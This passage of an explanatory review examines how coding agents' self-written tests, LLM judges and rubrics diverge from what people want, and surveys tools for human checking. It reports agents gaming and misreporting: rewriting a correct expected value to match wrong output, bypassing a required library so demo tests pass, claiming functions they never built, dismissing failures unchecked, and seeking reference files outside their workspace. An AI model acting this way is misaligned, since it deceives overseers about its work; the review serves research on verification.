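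Iacob and colleagues anchor their evaluators to outside labels, such as human grades for mathematical proofs and past decisions to accept or reject papers. One evaluator scores all the agents for a fixed period while the system develops rivals. A rival takes over only if it does better on the labels, and the system then discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the labelled set, then

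accuracy of new evaluator ≥ accuracy of old evaluator − 2η.

With estimates accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement can therefore be at most four points worse.

The guarantee covers only cases like the labelled ones. The reviewer that was too lenient towards AI-written papers had also learned from past decisions on papers. To correct this, the researchers collected AI-written papers that a previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and was right about 80% of the labelled papers. But this method assumes that all the collected papers deserved rejection, though no person had reviewed them.

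People also did not judge the improved writing agent's papers. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them on average, compared with 21.8% of the papers from an agent developed with a fixed evaluator. Individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the improved agent's papers, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer. The evidence for programming is stronger, because tests check whether the code works. The method solved 82.1% of new programming tasks, compared with 75.0% with a fixed evaluator.

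Good outside labels can't help if the software comparing an evaluator with them is faulty. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no usable ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

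Rating every program 3 can produce a lower average error than a real judge does, because a 3 is never more than two points off. Suppose the reference ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, while the constant rating's is 0.67. But the judge still ranks the best program highest, whereas the constant rating can't distinguish between the programs. A person discovered this problem during an audit, and the system had not detected it.

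## Observation of coding agents that test their own work

Coding agents routinely write and run tests, so researchers can observe self-written checks in use without training a model on them. An agent reads a request, writes code and tests, runs the tests, and changes the code or the tests until everything passes, then reports that the work is done. The tests help the agent find mistakes, but it stops looking for mistakes once the tests pass. To find out whether it stopped too early, researchers run tests that the agent never sees.

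### One misreading in both code and tests

Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100. An order of exactly $100 should get no discount, but the agent reads "over" as "at least". It writes code that applies the discount to orders of $100 or more and a test that checks that a $100 order costs $90. The test passes because the agent based both the code and the test on the same misreading.

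If the agent had understood the request but typed the wrong comparison sign, its test of the same case would have checked for a price of $100 and failed. An agent's own tests can reveal where its code differs from its reading of the request, but they can't show that it misread the request.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) distinguishes this shared misreading from two other problems. In one, the agent writes correct code but tests only orders of $50 and $150, so the tests will still pass if a later change breaks the $100 case. In the other, the agent makes the tests pass without doing what the shop wants, for instance by changing the expected price to whatever the code returns.

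Shared misreadings and untested cases are honest errors. Changing the expected price is gaming if the agent had good reason to think the old one was right. The code may fail hidden tests in both cases, so researchers have to look at what the agent did and wrote while working to tell honest error from gaming.

### How little a passing test adds

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks taken from the histories of open-source projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in two to ten stages. At every stage, it receives a requirements document and a list of the exact names, parameters and error messages to use. It builds on its own earlier code and never learns whether its code passed the hidden tests at any stage.

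The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Where the agent's last test run had failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests. When agents are compared on the same stage, the difference in hidden-test pass rates between those with passing and failing self-tests narrows to 5 percentage points.

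After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests, mostly because the code underneath was already broken. That is about 2 points higher than the 22.6% pass rate for all stages that followed a failure. After a successful stage, the difference was about 1 point (71.3% against 70.2%). In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error, though they repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages where they did.

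*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found much the same with smaller requests. Ten models were given 280 series of 20 requests from Python projects, with a new conversation for each request. The models ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, which implies a failure rate of about 9% without a passing run. Failures were probably rarer than in FEATUREARC because the changes were smaller. The developers' own solutions changed a median of 73 lines, compared with 426 lines of source code per stage in FEATUREARC.

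These comparisons don't show that testing is useless. An agent has usually corrected the mistakes its tests revealed before it submits its work, so the result of the last run is weak evidence of how many mistakes remain. Running code can improve results substantially. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32.9% of scientific programming tasks in a single attempt, but 65.9% when it could run and revise its code. Other models gained less, and some did worse on particular tasks.

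Agents also tend to explain away failing tests. In FEATUREARC, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 cases. Nearly half of the stages with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests, so many of these explanations may have been right. The agents were careless not to check them, but that isn't evidence that they knew their work was wrong.

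Cuadron and Gupta studied 300 failed submissions from five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the hidden evaluation, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. These cases are harder to excuse than the others because the agent had a direct warning, although it may have misjudged the warning's importance.

### Testing every criterion with the wrong answer

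Requiring a test for every item in the request might help, but agents often fail even when their checks are this thorough. Wang and colleagues found that the agents' checks already covered all the acceptance criteria in 68.4% of stages. Of these stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of those where the checks covered only some criteria.

In 62% of those failures, the agent had overlooked a failure in the previous stage. The researchers also found 239 stages that failed even though they did not follow a failed stage, the agent's checks covered every criterion, and its last tests passed. In 54.4% of these, the main cause was wrong logic or a misread specification. In another 24.3%, the agent had missed a case or implemented only part of the request.

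These failures can happen because a test needs a correct expected result as well as a relevant input. A test with an order of exactly $100 checks the right part of the shop's request, but if it expects a price of $90, incorrect code will pass. A list of which criteria have tests would still show this criterion as covered.

To check whether the hidden tests were unfair, one of the researchers examined the first failing expectation in 60 such stages. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations explicitly and implied another 12, and the remaining 14 followed from the project's existing code. The agents had the information they needed in all 60 cases, so the information limit described earlier doesn't explain these failures.

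Hidden tests are less reliable in BOBA, where models wrote the specifications from the tests. A model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures and concluded that in 795 of them the hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Those 795 are about 17% of all 4,787 failures in the analysis. Passing hidden tests is better evidence than passing tests the model wrote itself, but it doesn't prove that a developer would be satisfied.

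### What the error rates mean for a developer

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the quality of self-written tests directly. They had four models write test suites from specifications alone, then ran the suites on the project developers' correct code and on incorrect implementations of the same requests.

Let g be the share of programs that are correct before testing, a the share of correct programs that a suite accepts, and r the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

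g × a ÷ [g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)].

The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 100 programs, assuming that 80 are correct.

| Author of the tests | Correct programs accepted (a) | Wrong programs rejected (r) | Share of accepted programs that are correct | Correct programs rejected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 72% | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 82% | 52 |
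| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 71% | 56 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 91% | 46 |

A developer who accepted all 100 programs without testing would be right 80% of the time. If the developer accepted only programs that passed the tests by Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, fewer than 80% of those accepted would be correct. Passing a test is evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones (a > 1 − r). Fable 5's tests accepted 56% of correct programs and 87% of wrong ones.

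GLM-5.2's tests would make accepted programs more trustworthy by catching about 17 of the 20 wrong programs, but they would also reject 46 correct ones. Since 73% of the rejected programs would be correct, when a test fails, the developer should examine the test as well as the program.

The rejection rates are rough because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 29% for Fable 5 and from 23% to 78% for GPT-5.6. The researchers could measure these rates only on projects where the model had produced a wrong program, and those projects may be harder than average. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which model writes the best tests. The low acceptance of correct code is better established because it comes from many more projects.

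An agent that writes both the code and the tests keeps making changes until the two agree, so false alarms don't usually show up as rejected programs. If a test expects the wrong result, the agent may break correct code to make the test pass. An agent that has learned that its tests are often wrong may instead dismiss a correct test.

### How tests fail to catch wrong numbers

Hamdi and colleagues give the most detailed account of how self-testing fails. Their tasks use the finite-element method, which calculates how an object bends or moves by dividing it into many small pieces. A faulty program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers, so the choice of tests is especially important.

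The researchers gave six models 17 tasks with detailed specifications, using two agent systems. The agents completed 926 submissions, of which 249 failed an independent comparison with reference results. Language models classified the weaknesses in the agents' checks, and one submission could have several. The percentages are shares of the 249 failures.

| Weakness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
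| The tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The tests check only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that its method was correct |
| Code and tests share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both |
| The agent changes the test, or its interpretation of the result, instead of the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
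| The agent changes the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote part of a calculation and submitted it untested |
| The test is too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result |

The last example involves a tolerance, which is the largest difference that a test allows between the computed and expected values. Numerical programs need one because computers round numbers. If a beam should move by 0.001 metres and the tolerance is 0.01, a program that always returns 0 passes because it is wrong by only 0.001. GPT-5.6 Luna made this kind of mistake, and its program failed all six independent checks.

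The researchers classified only failed submissions, so the percentages don't show how risky each weakness is. Many successful agents may also have tested only a few simple situations. The judges disagreed about at least one label in 145 of the 249 cases, and another model made the final decision.

Most of these weaknesses look like mistakes rather than gaming. Changing a test to match wrong output comes closest to gaming, but an agent might do it because it has mistaken a correct test for a faulty one. Some agents showed a clearer sign of gaming in preliminary runs, when they tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace. The researchers then isolated the agents from those files.

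Writing correct code and writing good tests appear to be partly separate skills. In an evaluation where models could not run code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried having one model write the code and another test it. Neither model received further training, unlike the coder and tester in earlier experiments, which were trained together. The tester wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code, kept them for later versions, and decided when to submit. In one run, the coder, Fable, wrote a program that matched a known solution almost exactly for a simple deformation. The tester, Astra, then tried other loads and shapes, which led Fable to correct two errors in its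 calculations.

With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. In single responses, it was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. But the models couldn't run code in those single responses, so part of the gain may come from running code and using more computation. Testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170 across the two role assignments.

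### Delivering what the tests check

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines what happens when an agent can run accurate tests that leave out part of the request. It shows how an agent may treat a check once passing it becomes a sign that the work is complete. The study doesn't measure how well agents write tests, because the researchers supplied them.

The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. They received a working version to copy and explicit instructions to deliver a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can use. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demo application, but couldn't show whether that behaviour came from the library or from code written only for the demo.

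The researchers ran two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, nine times each. In the six runs without access to the tests, both versions produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the tests. In 11 of the other 12 runs, the agent used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11 runs, it bypassed the library for at least one of four major functions, such as sorting or selecting rows.

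To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, because the demo had its own copy of that function. In a Claude run where the demo used the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29 tests. Another GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line application file and delivered no library.

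Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them. It does qualify under the broader definition of raising a proxy reward without achieving what the person wants. The tests didn't check a requirement that the request stated plainly, and the agents that relied on them often failed to meet it.

It is less clear whether this was gaming or honest error. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it deliberately worked towards the tests. Some prompts also stated that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. But in several final messages, agents described library functions they hadn't delivered. They may have misrepresented their work, or they may not have noticed the difference.

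In the runs without supplied tests, the agents wrote unit tests that didn't use the table the way a user would, and their libraries failed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviour tests. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". This looks like poor judgment about what to test, since there was no supplied score to game. The study covers only one task and two versions of one product, so it can't show how common either failure is.

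In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported field data in which agents severely misstated their success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions. This figure doesn't measure how often agents game their checks, because an agent can make a false report after an honest but careless check. It also doesn't measure how often their work is wrong, because an agent that misreads the request in both its code and its tests can truthfully report that all tests passed.

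### How much a precise request helps

Sion and April found a more favourable result when a strong agent worked from precise specifications. In a preregistered study, they used three small services that keep track of earlier actions and planted 46 faults to see which tests would catch them. The agent's own programs were correct, so the researchers found no overfitting to the tests and no misreading shared by code and tests. However, the agent's tests missed subtle interactions between operations, leaving some behaviour untested.

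A verifier that started in a fresh conversation caught significantly more of the planted faults. It also pointed out ambiguities in the specifications, though its expected result was occasionally wrong. Using a model from another provider didn't improve detection further.

That last result is surprising given Cuadron and Gupta's experiment on code review. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They were also less likely to reject their own correct programs, so they may simply favour familiar solutions. Still, the pattern suggests a different model could sometimes catch a misreading the original model would repeat. Sion and April's study had no misreading for a second model to catch.

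Precise requests probably explain part of the difference between the studies, because they leave less room for misreading. But precision doesn't always prevent failure. Agents failed on plainly stated requirements in FEATUREARC's detailed specifications. The data table in *Building to the Test* came with a working example to copy, which left little doubt about how the table should behave. The finite-element tasks also had detailed specifications, but more than a quarter of completed submissions failed.

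The size of the task and the strength of the agent matter too. In FEATUREARC, success fell from 62.7% on the first stage to 28.5% on the complete feature, and first-stage success ranged from 52.1% to 83.6% across agents. Sion and April's services were small by comparison. None of these studies gave the same agent the same task in both precise and vague wording, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from precise wording.

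A vague request also makes an independent tester less useful. A tester in a fresh conversation can notice that "over $100" excludes an order of exactly $100. But if the shop complains only that the discount "feels unfair", the tester knows no more than the coder about what the shop means. A disagreement between them would still be useful if it led one of them to ask the shop.

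## Ways for people to check the translation

The shop knows what "feels unfair" means and the manager knows what "padded" means, so one remedy is to show them the check, but experiments with users suggest that one look at a list of criteria isn't enough. People often work out what they want only while judging outputs, and they tend to approve checks that look reasonable.

### Choosing checks by grading outputs

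Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool for developers who run the same prompt on many inputs and need checks for the outputs. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The developer can edit or delete them and add new ones.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge.
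3. While the developer waits, EvalGen shows them outputs to mark as good or bad.
4. EvalGen runs the candidates on the outputs, keeps the one that best fits the grades for each criterion, and reports how well it fits.

The fit depends on two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a check rejects, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. EvalGen combines them as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is poor:

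alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate).

Suppose a developer marks ten outputs as good and six as bad. One candidate rejects five of the bad outputs but also four good ones, so its alignment is 0.70. Another rejects three bad outputs and no good ones, so it has an alignment of 0.67. EvalGen would choose the first unless its false failures exceeded a limit the developer had set.

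The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses its own criteria. One task was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products without repeating anything negative from the reviews. SPADE received grades for all 100 descriptions, and its nine checks caught 49% of the bad ones. EvalGen received only 16 grades, but the researchers chose its criteria, and its four checks caught 73%. Each set of checks also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, which used medical transcripts, each system caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. Having a person choose the criteria can help more than collecting many extra grades, but it doesn't guarantee a good check.

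### Criteria that change during grading

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to write checks for a prompt that extracts the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Eight of them were pleased with the suggested criteria, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. They were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades, and their ratings of the match ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

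Many participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues were still unsure of their own criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed the criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. One of them also twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so even a careful record of grades can differ from what a person currently thinks.

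Grading more outputs also doesn't help when none of the candidate checks match what the person meant by a criterion. All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags. For one of them, this meant that the output could include "Nike" but not "#Nike". Another wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, so "Nike" was wrong too. Both received the same code, which searched for the "#" character. It worked for the first participant but not for the second, and more grades from the second would not have led EvalGen to a better candidate.

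EvalGen can show the result of every check on all 100 outputs, including those that nobody has graded. Eight of the nine participants looked mainly at outputs that a check had rejected, to see whether the rejection was fair. Only one went through the outputs row by row, which can also reveal bad outputs that every check accepts. Such outputs matter most if the checks become a reward, because training makes them more common.

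The study had only nine participants, each in one short session, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how large it usually is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. If they are right, a manager who approves a rubric before training is approving it only for the kinds of summary they have already thought about, and training then produces new kinds. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a later tool that gives users more room for such changes, letting them test and revise criteria repeatedly before applying them to a large dataset.

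### Confirming or rejecting concrete tests

A person may find a single example easier to judge than a general rule. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers about tests before it shows them any code. If a user asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no probably wants each shared element only once, and TiCoder discards the programs that return [2, 2].

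TiCoder has a model write many programs and many tests, runs every test on every program, and asks first about the test that divides the programs most evenly. The score of a test is

smaller group ÷ larger group,

where the groups are the programs that pass it and those that fail it. With ten programs, a test that five of them pass scores 1, and either answer removes half of the programs. A test that nine pass scores only 0.11, because the likely answer removes just one.

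In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 15 people, mostly PhD students and the rest from industry. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five candidate programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and one correct one. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked the participant to accept or reject two tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third hid the result of each test and asked the participant to supply it. Participants then said which program, if any, was correct.

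| | Programs only | Accept or reject tests | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the lower mental load with either kind of question. The differences in time were not significant, but the questions didn't seem to slow people down. The researchers had chosen tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, so the questions were probably more useful than a typical set would be.

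The form of the question greatly affected whether people made mistakes. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. All the participants who were asked whether [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0 correctly said yes. When the result was hidden, half of them answered 3. The researchers note that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Participants did reject some wrong tests, though. In another task, everyone who saw a test that wrongly accepted "Hello_world" as lowercase text rejected it.

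If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. If a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a correct program has a 59% chance of remaining after five questions (0.9⁵). In a simulation where the answers were always right, most of the benefit came from the first question. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 67% to 82% after one question and to 84% after five.

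### Reviewing a finished check

Developers can also ask people to review the rubric itself. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, did this at Google with rubrics for judging bug fixes. For each of 50 bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric using the bug report and a fix known to be correct. One engineer then edited each rubric, and a second confirmed the changes.

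The engineers changed 44 of the 50 rubrics, though half of the rubrics needed edits to no more than 14% of their length. They deleted text from 39 rubrics and added text to only three. Most often, they removed unnecessary demands, such as requiring a fix to be minimal. In ten, they loosened criteria that would have accepted only fixes resembling the known one.

The researchers conclude that the drafts were wordy rather than incomplete. That may be true here, because the model had a correct fix to work from. But reviewers find it easier to delete a line than to notice a missing one. In RubricBench, where models had only the request, missing criteria were the more serious problem, and reviewers who mostly deleted lines would not have added them.

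A judge agreed more closely with people about which fixes were valid when it used the edited rubrics instead of the drafts. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.57. The judge wrongly rejected a third of the valid fixes with the drafts, but only 7% with the edited rubrics. Part of this gain arose because the people whose verdicts served as the standard had also used the edited rubrics.

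*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps users improve a rubric by scoring it against a second rubric that describes good rubrics, explaining the score and suggesting changes. In an experiment with 36 people, a model rated rubrics written with the tool higher than rubrics written with simpler kinds of feedback. Those who used the tool also felt that it matched their own judgment better. But the rating covers general qualities, such as clear criteria and well-separated levels, so a precise ban on the word "may" could rate highly even if it isn't what the manager meant.

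Formal checks are harder to review, even for people with training. In *STL* (2023), 62 people judged whether a set of logical rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. They tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones. Their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that developers are also poor and overconfident judges of whether a model-written postcondition is correct.

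### Finding the cases worth asking about

If people approve too readily and tire quickly, a tool should show them the few cases where their answer matters most. This is a central idea in Lahiri's *Intent Formalization*, a proposed research programme in which models would turn requests into specifications that a computer can check, with as much detail as the risk justifies. A few tests may be enough for an ordinary function, while critical software might need a full logical specification and a proof that the code meets it. The most detailed specifications are complete enough for software to generate the program from them, and one system that does this has produced programs that read 20 standard network formats.

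Most of the evidence so far comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists several open problems, two of which directly affect how tools can question people. Tools need a way to rank specifications by how many bugs they would prevent, because comparing many versions of a large program takes a lot of computation. They also need to explain formal properties in ordinary language. *CONTRA* (2026) works on the ranking problem by asking a user only about choices that change what a program does, but leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

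For the second problem, a tool can translate the check back into plain English. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) gives the formal specification to a model that hasn't seen the original request, and a second model compares the resulting description with the request. If the first model knew what the check was meant to test, it might describe that instead of what the check actually tests. AutoIF also used back-translation, but only to discard contradictions. A manager could read the description directly. The three checks on the summaries would be translated as "the text is short, has a citation in every paragraph and avoids two words", which doesn't mention whether the text is true.

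Generated examples make such gaps easier to see. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write cases that satisfy or violate a requirement before anyone wrote the specification. One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. Many of the researchers' students had formalized this as "no professor is enrolled", forgetting that a professor can also be a student. An example with an enrolled person who is both would show that the rule is too strict, and one with an enrolled person who is neither would show that it is too lax.

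GPT-5 wrote three examples of each kind for each of 43 requirements, and 96% of the examples were valid. Cunha and Macedo then ran examples against thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. On average, one example of each kind failed to detect 38% of the wrong specifications, and five of each failed to detect 6%. The 38% and 6% figures cover only requirements for which every example was valid, which the researchers could tell from hidden solutions. Without those solutions, an ordinary user would have to find the invalid examples first.

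The model's remaining mistakes were often ones that people also make. GPT-5, like many students, took "colleagues" in the rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. Examples based on that misreading would support a specification with the same mistake. They would still help if the person who wrote the rule looked at them, because that person could object to a concrete case of two professors who share no course.

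### Writing the specification twice

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find misreadings without asking anyone. They had a model translate the same request into two formal languages and accepted the result only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proved the two versions equivalent.

The two languages must differ enough to keep the model from repeating its mistakes, but if they differ too much, even correct versions may not match. The method therefore builds a new pair of languages for each task. It samples ten specifications from the model and cuts them into fragments, which both languages use. Each language can express all ten samples, but the fragments fit together differently, so the model can't reuse the structure of one version when it writes the other. The model then writes ten specifications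 in each language.

In one task, a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. Only five of 30 ordinary attempts were correct, while eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed. A majority vote would have chosen the mistaken version. The paired languages led to the correct specification.

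Across two sets of programming tasks and three model settings, 44% to 69% of the accepted specifications were fully correct in tests, meaning they allowed all the right outputs and ruled out every faulty program. With voting, the range was 26% to 63%. The method achieved this partly by accepting far fewer specifications. It returned one for 29.8% of the easier tasks and 8.8% of the harder ones, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. For a check that will steer training, no answer is often better than a wrong one, but a developer would still have to handle most tasks some other way.

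Many accepted specifications were wrong because the two versions can share an error. On the easier tasks, when both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time, slightly less than the 25% for two versions in a single language. On the harder tasks, the rate was 6% with two languages and 10% with one. The versions in both languages come from the same ten samples, so a misreading shared by all ten is likely to survive the check. For example, a model that reads "padded" as "too long" could write a word limit in two languages and prove the two limits equivalent.

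Disagreement between the versions can be more informative than agreement. Another task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside a second word, but doesn't say what the result should be if the second word is empty. In one language, all ten specifications gave "true" for this case, while in the other, eight of ten gave "false". Ordinary attempts had mostly given "true", which hid the ambiguity. A user could decide which result is intended in a few seconds, but no proof can determine it.

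### Agents that audit tests

If a request already has tests, an agent can look for bad programs that pass them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, reports that wrong expected results are still a central problem, because they can let faulty code pass. Hidden tests written by experts also have gaps.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 programs that the programming contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. A coding agent wrote inputs meant to expose mistakes in these programs. It received each problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers counted a failure only if further checks confirmed it. They used eight accepted solutions to establish the expected output, simple exhaustive programs to settle disputes, and a separate program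 to confirm that the problem statement allowed the input.

One agent found faults in 589 of the accepted programs, or 2.9%, and five agents together found 906 faulty programs. Without the further checks, the audit would have flagged many correct programs. Of the 729 repeatable failures that the first agent produced, the researchers dropped 125 because a wider group of solutions agreed with the flagged program, and another 15 because they were only rounding differences. Across the five agents, they also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow.

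The official tests were still slightly better overall. When the researchers reran them on programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the faulty ones, while the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%. Each kind of test found bugs that the other missed, so it makes sense to use both.

This audit compares tests with a problem statement that nearly everyone reads the same way. An agent could likewise search for bad summaries that pass the manager's three checks, as the attacker in RubricArmor does with rubrics. But there is no set of eight accepted summaries to show what the manager would think of the summaries the agent finds, so the manager has to judge them.

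### An audit of the manager's checks

The following audit applies these methods to the manager's complaint about the summaries. Its five steps need some of the manager's time and a developer who can run the agent.

A table can show the original words of the feedback beside each check. A third column can give an example of a summary that would pass the check, because people notice a bad example more easily than a gap in a rule.

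| Manager's words | Check | A summary that passes |
|---|---|---|
| "feel padded" | Fewer than 300 words | 200 words, half of them background |
| "I don't trust them" | A citation in every paragraph | Cites a supplier contract for why customers returned jackets |
| "I don't trust them" | No "may" or "might" | States a guess about zips as a fact |

The manager would probably delete the third check and ask for a better second one. The developer should also ask the manager what the table leaves out. The manager might then mention a wrong figure in an earlier summary, which would explain the distrust and mean that a check on figures is needed.

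**People can test a check by comparing pairs of outputs that it ranks differently.** To test the word limit, the developer can show the manager a 320-word summary with no background and a 280-word summary that is half background, keeping everything else the same. The check ranks the second higher. If the manager prefers the first, the word limit is a poor translation of "padded".

Two well-chosen pairs can identify which of the four meanings of "padded" described earlier (length, repetition, background and opening remarks) the manager has in mind. The first pair could compare a short summary without repetition with a longer one without background or opening remarks. The manager's first choice narrows the meanings to two, and the second narrows them to one. If the manager makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, this finds the right meaning 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess.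 The manager may mean two of these things at once, so a "neither" button and a comment box are worth including.

**The manager can read the highest-scoring outputs after optimization.** The developer runs the agent against the corrected checks and gives the manager the summaries with the best scores. If the agent has found a shortcut, it is most likely to appear in these summaries. Ten may be enough to reveal a common shortcut, but they can't show how often it occurs, because the developer chose them for their scores.

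Estimating the rate takes a random sample of the finished work. If 5% of summaries have a serious fault, the chance that n random summaries include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If 5% of summaries have a fault, a manager who reads n randomly chosen summaries has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of finding at least one faulty summary. For that chance to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the manager needs to read 59 summaries. If the manager finds no fault in them, a fault rate of 5% or more is unlikely. For a fault that occurs in 1% of summaries, the manager would need to read 299. These figures assume that the manager recognizes every fault. A manager who notices only half of them would need to read 119 summaries to have the same chance of catching a 5% fault.

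**People can keep some human grades hidden from the model.** The manager could grade 40 summaries, and the developer could use 20 of the grades to improve the checks and set the rest aside. The hidden grades then serve the same purpose as the sealed outside test that protected the Atari agents. They stop being an independent test if the developer keeps adjusting the checks until they match the hidden grades.

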